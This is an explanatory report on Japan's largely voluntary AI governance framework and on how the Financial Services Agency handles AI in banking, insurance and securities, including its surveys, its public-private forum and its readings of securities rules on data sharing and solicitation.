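# Japan's Financial Services Agency and the country's light-touch AI governance

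## What does Japan's national AI framework consist of, and what does it require?

Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) supervises banks, insurers, securities firms and other financial businesses. Japan has no separate statute on AI in finance. When a bank uses AI to screen loan applications, for example, the FSA relies on the financial laws it already administers, its own non-binding AI Discussion Paper on the financial sector, and national AI policies that other parts of the government wrote for all industries.

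Lawyers distinguish hard law, which is binding statute and regulation, from soft law, which is guidance, principles and codes that carry no legal penalty of their own. Under the Banking Act, for instance, the FSA can order a bank to change how it runs its business, and a bank that defies the order faces penalties. A firm may still follow soft law because its supervisor, its customers or a court may take it as a description of what a careful firm does.

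Japan's national AI framework is mostly soft law. The economy and communications ministries publish voluntary guidelines for business. A 2025 statute, the AI Promotion Act, sets the direction of national policy and creates a cabinet-level headquarters, which has since produced a national plan and its own guidelines. A small technical institute works on how to test AI systems for safety. None of this lets the government fine a company over its use of AI, though in November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill that would add penalties to the statute.

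### The AI Guidelines for Business

Japan had AI guidance long before it had an AI statute. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) begins its list of national strategies with a set of "human-centric" principles from 2019. By 2022, businesses also had two sets of guidelines from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), one on developing AI and one on using it, and a third set from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) on governance. The ministries merged the three into the AI Guidelines for Business, took public comments on a draft for a month, and published Version 1.0 on 19 April 2024, according to their outline of that version, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024).

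MIC and METI have revised their voluntary guidelines several times since first publishing them. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025) dates Version 1.01 to November 2024 and Version 1.1 to 28 March 2025. The current version, *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (MIC and METI, 2026), came out on 31 March 2026.

The Guidelines divide companies by what they do with AI. Developers build or train AI models and systems, providers put AI into products or services and supply them to others, and business users use AI in their own business. The Guidelines have a common part for everyone, followed by a separate part for each role, as MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2”* (2026) shows.

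One company can hold more than one role. The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), a slide deck on the state of AI policy, includes a case study of a lending system from MUFG Bank and the AI company Sakana AI. For loans to Japanese companies, the system does the first analysis, runs financial simulations and drafts the bank's internal approval document. Sakana AI appears to be the developer and MUFG the business user, but if the bank helped train the system, it would be a developer as well. MUFG is also interested in using the system for other financial work within the group. If that meant supplying it to sister companies, the bank could become a provider too.

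The common part contains ten principles: human-centred AI, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. Few companies would object to these, but a compliance officer could do little with the list alone. The practical detail is in the parts for each role and in a long appendix. MIC and METI say the main text covers the "why" and the "what", and the appendix covers the "how".

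They recommend agile governance, in which a company analyses the risks of a particular use, sets goals, puts controls in place, runs the system and evaluates the results. It repeats the process when the technology or the use changes, rather than checking the system once against fixed rules. This approach appeals to regulators because detailed rules about AI quickly become outdated. The drawback is that a company has no clear rule to follow. It has to judge for itself whether its controls are good enough, and it may not find out that someone disagrees until something goes wrong.

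Version 1.2 is an example of the method. In MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), a presentation on the update, the ministries attribute it to the spread of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and of "physical AI" such as robots. Their expert advisers wanted the text to name specific risks and give examples of countermeasures, though more examples would lengthen a document they already worried was getting too long for small businesses and local governments that were just starting out. The advisers also questioned whether the three roles still matched how companies work.

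### The AI Promotion Act

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, a few months after a government study group set out its thinking in an interim report. The Act took effect partially on 4 June and fully on 1 September 2025. Japanese Law Translation publishes an official English text, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025). As the title suggests, the Act mainly promotes AI, and most of its 28 articles give the government tasks such as supporting research (Article 11), sharing computing facilities and data sets (Article 12) and training specialists (Article 14). The Act bans no uses and sets no risk tiers, which is its clearest difference from the EU AI Act.

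Article 7, the provision that directly concerns companies, applies to anyone who develops or provides AI products or services or uses AI in business, including banks and insurers. Such a business "is to endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries through AI. It also "must cooperate with the measures implemented by the national government" and with those of local governments. This second duty is firmer than the one for research institutes (Article 6) and citizens (Article 8), who need only endeavor to cooperate. The Act does not specify what cooperation would involve.

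Article 16, on investigation, requires the national government to gather information on AI trends, analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use of AI has infringed people's rights and interests, and consider how to respond. On that basis, the government gives guidance, advice and information to businesses and others, or takes "other necessary measures". It is hard to read a power of compulsion into that phrase, since the Act has no procedure for issuing an order and no sanction for defying one. The Act also doesn't let officials enter a company's premises or demand its documents.

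Under Articles 7 and 16 together, a company under investigation has a legal duty to cooperate if the Cabinet Office sends it questions, but the Act imposes no penalty for refusing. The company may well face penalties under another law. The Cabinet Office presents the Act as an addition to the criminal code and the laws of each industry, which keep their own penalties whether or not AI is involved.

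Article 13 of the Act instructs the government to draw up guidelines, in line with international norms, for the appropriate development and use of AI. This gives part of Japan's soft law a statutory basis but does not make the guidelines binding. One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a law firm newsletter, says that Article 7 is in effect the only article that addresses companies and that the Act contains no penalties. It also warns clients not to assume they need do nothing, because the guidelines fill the gaps and work in practice as a code of conduct.

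### How the government has used Article 16

The Cabinet Office started investigating before the new headquarters existed. *ＡＩ法に基づく調査研究等について*, its paper on research under the Act, describes its first two studies, one on AI that generates sexual deepfakes and the other on AI in hiring and staff evaluation.

For the deepfake study, officials looked at about 50 web apps reportedly used to make such images. Only a handful could still make them. Cloud companies had cut off the rest, or told them to disable the function, for breaking the companies' terms of service. Downloadable software was a harder problem because cloud companies cannot switch off programs on people's own computers. More than 10,000 image and video generators were freely available, some of them capable of sexual deepfakes, and instructions that a secondary-school pupil could follow were in circulation.

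The hiring study is more relevant to finance because it also concerned software that helps an organisation judge people. Officials interviewed several of the main developers and some of the companies using their products. The developers had taken steps on fairness and transparency, and the companies using the products said that a person made the final decision. Officials found no major problem, but suspected that some of the newer AI interview products paid too little attention to fairness. Interviews with a few established firms are a weak test of that suspicion, because they leave out the firms most likely to neglect fairness. Using AI in this way was still fairly rare. The paper cites a survey in which 22% of job-seekers in their early twenties had sat an AI interview, and OECD figures that put the use of AI in staff evaluation at 11% in Japan and 90% in the United States. Both studies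 ended with a commitment to keep monitoring the issue and to consider measures with the relevant ministries.

Two later cases involved named companies. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office asked X Corp to immediately improve Grok, Elon Musk's AI service, which people were using to make fake sexual images of real people. According to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026), X Corp had not replied by 16 January, and the responsible minister, Kimi Onoda, said the government would look at every option, "including legal measures". The Malaysian news agency Bernama reported that the government might issue guidance under the AI law if nothing improved. In February Onoda criticised Seedance 2.0, a video generator from the Chinese company ByteDance, over its use of copyrighted material. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Minister Onoda Raps ByteDance’s New AI Video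 Model* (2026), the government planned to establish the facts and seek improvements together with the company.

These were requests, which are weaker than formal guidance. In the Grok case, the government reserved guidance as its next step, and guidance is the strongest measure the Act allows. Publicity may put more pressure on companies than the statute does. A minister who criticises a company by name can drive away its customers. A large company with a reputation in Japan will probably care about that, but it is less clear why an anonymous developer of deepfake software would.

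### The AI Strategy Headquarters, its plan and its guidelines

The AI Strategy Headquarters was set up when the Act took full effect in September 2025. The Prime Minister chairs it, the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the Minister for AI Strategy are its deputies, and every other minister is a member (Articles 22 to 24). Its subordinate bodies are a council of senior officials, a working-level group and a panel of 16 outside experts from business and universities.

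Since all ministers are members, the FSA is represented by the Minister of State for Financial Services. Satsuki Katayama held both that post and the finance ministry in December 2025, when she discussed AI in lending to small regional businesses, according to Mondo Visione's *Press Conference By KATAYAMA Satsuki, Japan Minister Of Finance* (2025). FSA staff also take part in the working-level group. The head of the agency's risk analysis division attended in January 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第 2 回人工知能戦略推進会議幹事会 議事要旨* (2026).

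The Headquarters coordinates the government and does not regulate companies. Its main job is to draft the national AI Basic Plan, which the Cabinet then adopts (Articles 18 and 20). It can request materials and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations. It may also "ask for necessary cooperation" from anyone else, but only where it finds this particularly necessary (Article 25).

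On 19 December 2025 the Headquarters adopted the guidelines that Article 13 calls for, and on 23 December the Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan. The plan has three principles: promoting innovation while dealing with risk, responding quickly and flexibly, and treating domestic and foreign policy as one. Its measures fall under four headings, which appear in the Cabinet Office's draft, *人工知能基本計画（案）*: faster adoption of AI, stronger development capacity, leadership in AI governance, and continuous change towards a society that works with AI. The plan commits ministries to carrying out work but does not require private companies to do anything.

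The December guidelines are addressed to companies, research institutes, public authorities and ordinary citizens. Their ten elements are nearly the same as the ten principles in the AI Guidelines for Business, and they include a recommendation to match effort to risk. Businesses should run a system of AI governance, be open enough to earn the trust of the people affected, use technical means to keep AI safe, and show consideration for those whose data they use. Following the guidelines is voluntary. The government distributes them through the usual channels between ministries and industries. In March 2026, for example, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare sent them to the Japan Hospital Association with a request to pass them on to members (*「人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の適正性確保に関する指針」の周知について（依頼）*, 2026).

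A company therefore has two overlapping sets of national guidelines. The December text is shorter, has a basis in statute and covers everyone. The AI Guidelines for Business are older and far more detailed, and are more useful to a firm that wants to know what to do in practice.

The first plan lasted about half a year before the Cabinet replaced it on 14 July 2026 with the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026). The Cabinet intends to revise the plan every year in principle. The second plan keeps the four headings and adds a fourth principle, about trying things and learning from them. In it, the Cabinet expresses more concern about risk, citing large failures from chains of malfunctioning agents, uncertainty over who is responsible when an agent acts, and cyberattacks that AI carries out by itself. It commits the government to more agile use of Article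 16 and to continuous review of the rules, "including the AI Act".

As part of that review, a Cabinet Office working group considered a draft on 11 November 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). The draft would require companies responsible for AI above a certain level of performance to take safety measures and report to the government. The government could issue recommendations and then orders, with penalties for disobeying the orders. On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined an amending bill along these lines, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026).

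*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports the most specific figures: fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders, and up to a year in prison for individuals. It also reports that the bill provides for on-site inspections and covers foreign developers such as OpenAI and Google. These are press figures for a bill that the Diet has yet to pass, so they could easily change. The performance threshold is the important detail for finance, because if the duties fall on the companies that make or supply the most capable models, a bank that only uses such a model may have no new duties.

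### The Japan AI Safety Institute

The government set up the Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) in February 2024, before the Act and shortly before the AI Guidelines for Business. Fumio Kishida, then Prime Minister, had ordered its creation two months earlier. The institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public corporation. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第２回）議事概要* (2025), the minutes of an expert panel meeting, lists the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, under that agency. Murakami is also an executive at Sompo Holdings, an insurance group.

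The institute studies how to evaluate AI safety, works on standards and methods for doing so, and deals with its counterparts abroad. Its two best-known publications are a guide to what evaluators should check, such as harmful output, fairness and security, and a guide to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It has also led joint testing in an international network of such institutes.

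The institute has no regulatory powers. The AI Promotion Act does not mention it, so the Act gives it no right to make a company hand over a model for testing, and no company needs its approval to release one. Its influence depends on whether others use its methods. Cabinet Office slides from July 2026 list thirteen government bodies as its partners, including the police and the agriculture ministry but not the FSA. The omission may not matter much in practice, since the FSA can read the institute's published guides, but it suggests that finance was not a priority when the government designed the institute.

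The first Basic Plan called for Japan AISI to roughly double its staff, with Britain's AI Security Institute as the model. The second plan expands its work to include safety guidelines for AI agents, evaluation of the most capable models for threats to national security, and the collection of reports on vulnerabilities and incidents. The Cabinet Office also wants a mechanism for incorporating the institute's test results into each ministry's rules and guidelines. If that works, the institute's technical findings could become supervisory expectations for banks without the institute gaining any powers of its own.

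The table gives the position in early December 2026, before any amendment of the Act.

| Instrument | Issuer | Addressees | Binding force | Consequence of non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guidelines for Business, Version 1.2 | MIC and METI | AI developers, providers and business users | Voluntary | None under the Guidelines; other laws still apply |
| AI Promotion Act | The Diet | Mainly the government; businesses under Article 7 | Binding statute | No penalty; guidance or advice under Article 16 |
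| Second AI Basic Plan | The Cabinet, from a Headquarters draft | Ministries and agencies | Government policy; no duties for private firms | None for firms |
| December 2025 guidelines under Article 13 | AI Strategy Headquarters | Public authorities, research institutes, businesses and citizens | Voluntary | None under the guidelines; other laws still apply |
| Safety evaluation and red-teaming guides | Japan AISI | Mainly AI developers and providers | Voluntary technical guidance | None |

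## How does the FSA's approach fit into the national framework?

Shortly before the AI Promotion Act, two expert bodies, the AI Strategic Council and the AI Institutional Study Group, advised the government to leave AI in essential services to the ministries that already regulate those services. Finance's place in national AI policy comes from this recommendation, which appeared in an interim report that the Cabinet Office published on 4 February 2025. The FSA works within this division of labour and takes its policy on new rules from the same report.

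### The division of labour

The experts used "essential services" to mean the infrastructure and services on which daily life and the economy depend. They grouped these with medical devices and self-driving cars as areas where a failure could endanger people or spread from one system to others. They wrote that, for now, the ministry in charge of each industry should deal with AI under its existing laws and guidelines. If these cannot adequately address a new risk, they recommended that the government first clarify how the current rules apply, and then consider changing them or writing new ones.

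The experts did not name finance in their report, but the FSA's summary adds the words "including some financial services". That is a reasonable reading, since a bank failure is a classic example of harm that spreads, although the FSA does not say which services it means. The added wording makes little practical difference because the FSA's statutes cover the firms it supervises either way.

For AI in general, the experts wanted binding rules only for risks that companies cannot be expected to handle voluntarily. They accepted that penalties let the state compel companies, which guidance cannot do. But they thought that it takes time to define what a rule should forbid, and that a bad rule can hold back a whole field. They also thought Japanese companies were so conscientious about compliance that a new rule might make them more cautious than it required.

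However, in a 17-country survey included in the same report, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share in any country, and 77% thought AI needed regulation. If people avoid AI because they distrust the rules, leaving the rules unchanged could also slow adoption. The FSA cites this low confidence as an obstacle to using AI, but its remedy is to explain existing law better.

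### The FSA's version of the policy

The FSA set out its position in March 2025, in the FSA's *AI Discussion Paper (Version 1.0)* (2025). Its basic stance is technology-neutral, meaning that the same legal duties apply whether or not a firm uses AI. A lender cannot excuse an unlawful decision by blaming its model, and it takes on no extra duties under financial law merely because it has bought one. (The experts behind the interim report used the term a little differently, for the principle that regulation should not force or favour a particular technology.)

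Neutrality settles whether a rule applies, but often leaves unclear how it applies. For example, a rule on what a salesperson may tell a customer was written for humans, so a bank that wants to use a chatbot instead still has to work out how to comply with it. The FSA therefore promises to "provide safe harbors by clarifying the application of regulations". Clarification is useful, but it is weaker than a safe harbour in the usual legal sense, which is an assurance that conduct within stated limits will not count as a breach.

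The FSA also warns firms about the "risk of not taking actions". It argues that a firm that avoids AI may fall behind and eventually struggle to offer good services. It compares AI to the internet, which almost nobody thought fit for financial transactions when it first became commercial about thirty years ago. The FSA hopes small firms in particular will benefit, because they can use a ready-made generative model without collecting data and training one themselves.

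The FSA is unusual among supervisors in listing inaction as a risk, and a cautious bank might feel pushed to act. To reassure firms, the FSA promises to work through problems in dialogue with them and to avoid administrative action that would unduly discourage them. It keeps all its powers, however, and a bank that harms customers through careless use of AI can still face action under the Banking Act.

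The FSA's approach to new rules closely follows the interim report. It will first encourage firms to comply with existing laws, supervisory guidelines and principles. It will then check, through dialogue with firms, whether these requirements are clear enough and address the risks adequately. If it finds a significant gap, it will consider revising principles and guidelines before considering legislation, which it does not rule out.

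The FSA has its own soft law that it could revise. In 2021, for example, it issued principles on model risk, the danger that a firm makes bad decisions because a mathematical model is wrong or staff misuse it. The FSA has not defined a "significant" gap or set a date for looking for one, and much depends on what firms choose to tell it.

### What the AI Discussion Paper is not

The FSA says the paper does not set out what the agency looks for when it monitors firms or specific steps it wants them to take. An examiner should therefore not criticise a bank simply for departing from it. The FSA also says firms need not solve every problem the paper describes before they adopt AI. It calls its analysis preliminary and wants the paper to be a basis for discussion.

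The disclaimer is probably sincere, but a bank's compliance department may not rely on it completely. The FSA's revised edition, *AIディスカッションペーパー（第1.1版）* (2026), adds that agency staff will refer to the paper's examples of risk reduction when firms ask for advice. The agency also intends to keep discussing with firms whether they manage AI model risks properly. A bank that knows which examples its supervisor will refer to has good reason to copy them, whatever their formal status.

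Still, the FSA uses firmer language when it wants firms to act. In April 2026 it met the Japan Securities Dealers Association, the industry's self-regulatory body (FSA, 2026). On AI, it offered Version 1.1 as a reference, encouraged firms to improve their business models and invited them to consult the agency "without hesitation", but set no deadlines. On break-ins to online trading accounts, it asked firms to make phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication mandatory by the end of June.

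### The 2024 survey

Before writing Version 1.0, the FSA surveyed firms between 3 October and 15 November 2024 and interviewed some of them, along with technology suppliers. The survey was voluntary, and 130 firms replied. About 40% were banks and other deposit-takers, while securities and other investment firms and insurers made up just over 10% each.

More than 90% of the respondents used AI. The figure covers both generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and what the FSA calls conventional AI, such as a model that detects fraud or scores loan applicants. Among firms with any AI, over 70% let ordinary staff use generative AI, typically to summarise, translate or correct documents. Hardly any firms let it answer customers directly, and when it helped with customer service, an employee usually checked the output first.

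Many firms had consulted the AI Guidelines for Business when they wrote their internal rules on AI. The first version was less than six months old when the survey began, so national soft law reached the financial sector quickly. Firms also drew on guidance from industry bodies and on foreign legislation, including EU law. Firms that consulted a document did not necessarily follow it, and the published results do not show which parts they adopted.

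Many respondents asked the FSA to clarify how existing regulation applies to AI. They most often wanted clarity on personal data, followed by IT governance, model risk and cybersecurity. Personal data is an awkward subject for a system that divides AI governance by industry, because Japan's data protection law applies across industries and the main guidance on it comes from the Personal Information Protection Commission. The FSA therefore cannot settle firms' most common question by itself.

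The survey is a useful guide to what firms were doing and worrying about, but it is a poor measure of how common AI was because firms with an AI project had more reason to reply. The FSA cautions that the 90% figure describes only the respondents. It also did not analyse the answers by size or type of firm, partly because the number of replies varied widely between sectors, so the results cannot show how small regional lenders compared with Tokyo megabanks.

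A Bank of Japan survey gives some idea of the possible bias. In April and May 2024, it found that about 60% of the institutions it asked, mainly deposit-takers, used conventional AI and about 30% used generative AI. Many must have used both, so the share using at least one must have been below the combined total of about 90%. Adoption grew between the two surveys, and the FSA asked a wider range of firms, but the FSA's figure still looks high for the sector as a whole.

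### From Version 1.0 to Version 1.1

The FSA published Version 1.0 on 4 March 2025 and said it would form a study group with the industry to explore the issues further. On 14 May it presented the plan at the government's AI liaison meeting, two weeks before the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act. Its slides gave a timetable that the FSA had set itself and went on to keep, with the study group running from June to December and a revised paper following in March 2026. The slides also left room for revising guidelines along the way.

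By June the study group had become the AI Public-Private Forum. According to the FSA's opening presentation on 18 June, the agency planned seven meetings, roughly one a month, and streamed them on YouTube. It wanted to concentrate on generative AI, share examples of good practice and identify points of law that needed clarifying. Ryosuke Ushida (2025), a former head of the FSA's innovation office, recalls in *金融分野の健全なＡＩ利活用の推進に向けた官民連携の方向性* that firms had asked for plenty of concrete examples in Version 1.0 to guide their own work, and asked for more after it was published.

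Fourteen organisations were due to speak at the first meeting, among them associations of banks, insurers, securities firms and accountants. The panel that followed had executives from Sumitomo Mitsui Financial Group, the insurer Tokio Marine, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks. These people knew how AI works inside a financial firm, but most of them had an interest in selling or using more of it. The agenda listed no consumer group, whereas the government's study group had included a consumer adviser. Later meetings may have been broader, but if they were not, the FSA learned much more about what slows firms down than about what customers object to.

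The FSA published Version 1.1 on 3 March 2026. It revised the paper mainly because firms had moved faster than expected towards using generative AI with customers. Almost none did so in late 2024, but by the end of the Forum some were offering such services within narrow limits and others were preparing to. One firm introduced an avatar in August 2025 that answered enquiries and handled changes of address. Version 1.1 adds material on these services and on AI agents, and answers to several legal questions that firms had raised.

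Version 1.1 still uses adoption figures from autumn 2024, as its section headings make clear, because the FSA did not repeat its survey. For customer-facing services, the paper relies on firms' accounts at the Forum, which show that such services exist but not how many firms offer them.

Version 1.1 also shows how loosely the FSA's policy is connected to national policy. The FSA summarises the AI Promotion Act, the first AI Basic Plan and the December 2025 guidelines as background, but does not use them to set any new task for firms. The closest connection is on agile governance, where it refers readers to the AI Guidelines for Business, but the economy and communications ministries issued a new version of those Guidelines four weeks after Version 1.1. No one is required to keep the documents consistent, so a bank has to check for itself whether a change in one affects how it reads the other.

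### The other bodies a bank deals with

The Bank of Japan studies how the institutions it does business with use generative AI and manage the risks. It published survey reports in October 2024, September 2025 and August 2026. According to the Shinkin Central Bank Research Institute's *信用金庫における生成AIの活用* (2025), about half of the institutions were using generative AI by the 2025 survey, and a little over 90% were using, trying or considering it. Use had grown markedly among regional banks and shinkin banks, which are cooperatives that lend mostly to local people and small businesses. This series is a better source than the FSA's single survey for tracking adoption among deposit-takers.

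The Center for Financial Industry Information Systems (FISC) publishes detailed security standards for financial institutions' computer systems. In September 2024 it examined what AI meant for those standards, and in March 2025 it added items on AI to the thirteenth edition. The standards are not statute, but they are much closer to engineering practice than anything in the AI Discussion Paper, and they matter more to a bank's IT department. Firms told the FSA that they had used FISC documents in writing their AI rules. A bank's ordinary security review can therefore include AI requirements even without an AI regulation.

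Japan AISI appears to have no formal link with the FSA or any specific role in finance. In Version 1.1, the FSA describes the work of the Bank of Japan and FISC but does not mention the institute. The institute was not due to speak at the Forum's first meeting, and the FSA is not among the institute's listed partners. The nearest thing to a connection is the institute's director, the insurance executive Akiko Murakami, who was deputy chair of the study group behind the interim report. Staff of the two bodies may well talk informally.

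The FSA and Japan AISI seem to be missing an opportunity to help financial firms evaluate generative AI. Firms told the FSA that they had no settled way to measure the performance of these systems, which can give different answers to the same question and which outside suppliers update frequently. Some hoped that the authorities or a private body would eventually produce guidelines. Japan AISI works on evaluating AI systems, but its guides are for AI in general. Someone would still have to work out what error rate is acceptable for a system that explains insurance policies, and so far neither body has taken that on.

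### The pilot for regional banks

The FSA both promotes AI and supervises its use. *金融分野のイノベーション推進に向けた金融庁の取り組み* (FSA innovation staff, 2026) lists promoting AI as one of the innovation office's three main activities, along with running a help desk for financial technology firms and a programme that supports experiments. The same office handles comments on the AI Discussion Paper. The agency has also worked with a national research institute to develop a system for translating financial documents between Japanese and English, using texts collected from across the industry because no single firm had enough.

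The FSA's current project is a generative AI pilot for regional financial institutions, which often lack the specialists that large banks employ. *生成AIを活用した地域金融機関のDX化に向けた実証研究事業* (January 2026) sets out the plan. The government's supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 funds the pilot through a programme that helps turn research into practical use.

The FSA mainly intends the system to answer customers' questions by searching the bank's documents and FAQs, and to look up companies' accounts and other business information for staff. The project is to develop these uses, assess them against the law and compliance standards, improve them, and publish the lessons as guidance for other regional institutions. The FSA hopes the time saved will go into lending and advice for local businesses.

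This could help more than another general document. A small bank may find little it can copy in a description of a megabank's AI committee, but it could use a tested system that comes with the legal analysis. It is somewhat awkward for a supervisor to sponsor a product and then examine the banks that adopt it. If the guidance turns out to be wrong, the FSA will find it hard to blame a bank for following it.

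The FSA invited contractors to submit proposals for the pilot in a tender notice of 9 February 2026, and they had until 6 March to request the documents. As of early December 2026, it is unclear who won the contract, whether any bank has started testing or when the guidance will appear.

Some of the intended users have formed their own group in the meantime. Two shinkin banks, Johnan and Kyoto Chuo, set it up to share how they use generative AI, and 29 others joined them at its first event in October 2025. The group plans to meet monthly but is open only to shinkin banks that have bought a particular company's chat software. If the FSA issues its guidance, it would be available to the rest.

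## What happens when a financial firm has a concrete legal question about AI?

Whether a financial firm may use AI in a particular way depends on ordinary financial law. That law is binding, and the FSA cannot waive it in a discussion paper. But the FSA can explain how it interprets the law, and in Version 1.1 it does so for an example raised at the AI Public-Private Forum.

In the example, a securities firm gives generative AI its conversations with customers, their profiles and their past trades. The AI then either helps salespeople or recommends investments directly to customers. Firms wanted to know whether they could share the conversations with the subsidiary that builds the system, whether data scientists could look at them, and whether the AI's recommendations would count as "solicitation".

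### Sharing conversations with a subsidiary

The subsidiary needs real conversations, and some of them may contain non-public information. Article 153 of the Cabinet Office Ordinance on Financial Instruments Business generally bars a securities firm from exchanging non-public information about issuers and certain others with its parent companies and subsidiaries. The firm could remove this information before sharing the conversations, but it would have to search through many recorded conversations to find it.

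The FSA says the firm does not necessarily have to. Article 153 exempts information needed to maintain and manage computer systems, provided the firm takes proper measures to prevent leaks from the department that does this work. The established interpretation already treated system development as part of maintenance and management, and the FSA confirms that this includes developing AI. Its English summary, JFSA's *Overview of Revisions to AI Discussion Paper (Version 1.1)*, states more bluntly that the firm "may provide customer conversation data including non-public information".

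This is the FSA's clearest answer. A firm knows which rule applies, which exception it can use and what condition it must meet. Summaries of the FSA's papers by law firms and research institutes can blur these details. Daiwa Institute of Research (2026), in *金融分野における AI 規制の在り方*, says the permission depends on strict governance requirements, access controls and audits. The FSA's text sets only the condition about leaks, although a firm would probably need access controls to meet it.

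The answer also deals with only one rule. The same conversations contain personal data, the subject on which firms most often wanted clarity. Here the FSA reports the views of experts at the Forum instead of giving its own:

- A firm that hands personal data to a developer has to supervise the developer as a contractor.
- It may not need to list AI training among its stated purposes for the data, by analogy with official guidance on producing statistics. For the later use of AI on a customer's data, much depends on whether the customer could reasonably expect it.
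- If staff enter customer data into an outside AI service, the firm has to check, among other things, that the provider will not train on the data without its instruction.
- The restriction on sending personal data abroad depends on where the AI company is based, and the location of its servers matters for some other safeguards.

This is practical advice, but it binds neither the FSA nor the Personal Information Protection Commission.

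### Letting data scientists see inside information

A customer who runs a listed company might mention a merger before the company announces it. Data scientists who analyse the conversation would then have inside information. Article 123 of the same ordinance requires securities firms to take necessary and appropriate measures to prevent unfair trading on such information. A Japan Securities Dealers Association rule also requires them to keep the information from departments that do not need it, for example by physically separating the department that handles it.

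The FSA says that giving data scientists access to data does not by itself mean that a firm's controls are inadequate. It judges adequacy case by case, on the substance, and expects the firm to first specify why and how it will use the data and what procedures will protect it. It also refers firms to the association's 2022 guidance and to existing practice.

Firms therefore know little more than that there is no flat ban on access. They still have to decide, for example, whether to log every file a data scientist opens or restrict data scientists' own share dealing. The FSA's answer is also only about people, and does not address the possibility that the AI itself could reveal confidential information. If the AI draws on every conversation when it helps salespeople, it might mention one customer's merger in its notes on another.

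### When a recommendation becomes solicitation

Japan's main securities law, the Financial Instruments and Exchange Act, sets selling rules that apply when a firm solicits a customer. For example, the firm must not claim that an uncertain investment is sure to make money, and it must consider whether the product suits the customer's knowledge, experience, finances and aims.

The Act does not define solicitation. Under the general interpretation, which the FSA also applies to AI, it is an act directed at a particular user to draw them into a financial transaction. Whether the use of a given system counts as solicitation again depends on the case, and the firm first has to specify what the AI is for and how it approaches customers.

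A system that studies a customer's trades and then urges that customer to buy a particular fund almost certainly meets the definition of solicitation. A chatbot that explains index funds to anyone who asks probably does not. The difficult cases are in between, such as a chatbot that replies when a customer asks which of five funds would suit them best.

If problems specific to AI become clear as firms use it more, the FSA may consider how much the AI influences investors and how far sales staff are involved. The FSA mentions these factors only as matters it may examine later, although Daiwa Institute of Research treats them as criteria the FSA already applies. In the meantime, a cautious firm can treat every recommendation as solicitation and follow the selling rules, but it then has to work out how a machine can comply with them.

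The FSA wants to see a concrete use of AI before it further interprets the law on either inside information or solicitation, while a firm may want the interpretation before it pays to develop that use. The FSA has a good reason to wait, since a general ruling on AI recommendations would have to cover systems with little in common. But while it waits, the firms that go first bear most of the risk of developing a system without knowing how the law applies to it.

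### Examples of how to reduce the risk

Version 1.1 also has examples of precautions for AI that deals with customers. Financial institutions described them at the Forum, and the FSA sorted them into four groups.

The design and testing measures start with controls on what the AI can say. A firm can make it answer from selected documents, choose a more capable model, or filter out improper answers such as a guarantee of profit. Firms also suggested using the AI for administrative procedures first, extending it to financial transactions as they gain experience, and letting customers choose a human service instead. They would test all these controls before release.

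Another group of measures covers what customers see. The firm tells customers beforehand that AI will answer and may make mistakes, and it shows the sources of the AI's answers. Customers can switch to a person at any time. Some firms were considering dividing the conversation into phases and letting a customer move on only after the system had checked their understanding.

To monitor the AI, a firm can log conversations, especially in riskier situations, look for improper answers and contact customers where necessary. It can use figures to check whether the AI favours particular products, document the logic behind recommendations and ask a third party to review it. The governance measures are more general and include involving senior management, training staff, matching effort to risk and reviewing controls throughout the system's life.

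These measures are sensible, and the statistical check looks especially useful because biased selling may become apparent only across thousands of conversations. However, many of the measures were still under consideration when firms described them, and the FSA doesn't say how well they work or how many a firm needs. Even so, FSA staff draw on the examples when they advise firms on risk management and governance. A firm that warns that AI can make mistakes must still comply with the selling rules.

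### Where a firm can ask

A firm usually asks the FinTech Support Desk, which the FSA opened in 2015 as a single contact point for legal and other questions about innovative business. According to Version 1.1, the desk had taken 2,603 consultations on all kinds of innovation by December 2025, or about five a week. The AI questions have included investment advice services, chatbots and making insurance work more efficient.

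The desk gives no written replies because it puts speed first. A quick conversation helps a firm decide whether an idea is worth pursuing. But if an examiner questions the project two years later, the firm may have only its own notes of what the desk said.

The FSA suggests that firms wanting a written answer use options such as the grey-zone procedure under the Industrial Competitiveness Enhancement Act. Under this procedure, a business describes a concrete plan and asks the government in advance whether a particular regulation applies to it. It would suit the solicitation question well, but only once the firm has designed its service in enough detail to describe it.

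A firm that wants to try something without precedent can also apply to the FinTech Proof-of-Concept Hub. The FSA forms a team to support the experiment, brings in other ministries if necessary, and publishes the results, including its legal findings. The AI project the FSA cites is old, with results from August 2018. Participants tested whether AI could look for compliance breaches in what staff told customers and pick out complaints from sales records.

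### Does this amount to a safe harbour?

Of the FSA's three answers, the one on systems subsidiaries comes closest to a safe harbour in the usual legal sense. A firm that meets the condition can rely on an exception in binding law, although it has to judge for itself whether its measures against leaks are good enough. The ordinance already contained this exception, so the FSA clarified existing protection rather than adding to it.

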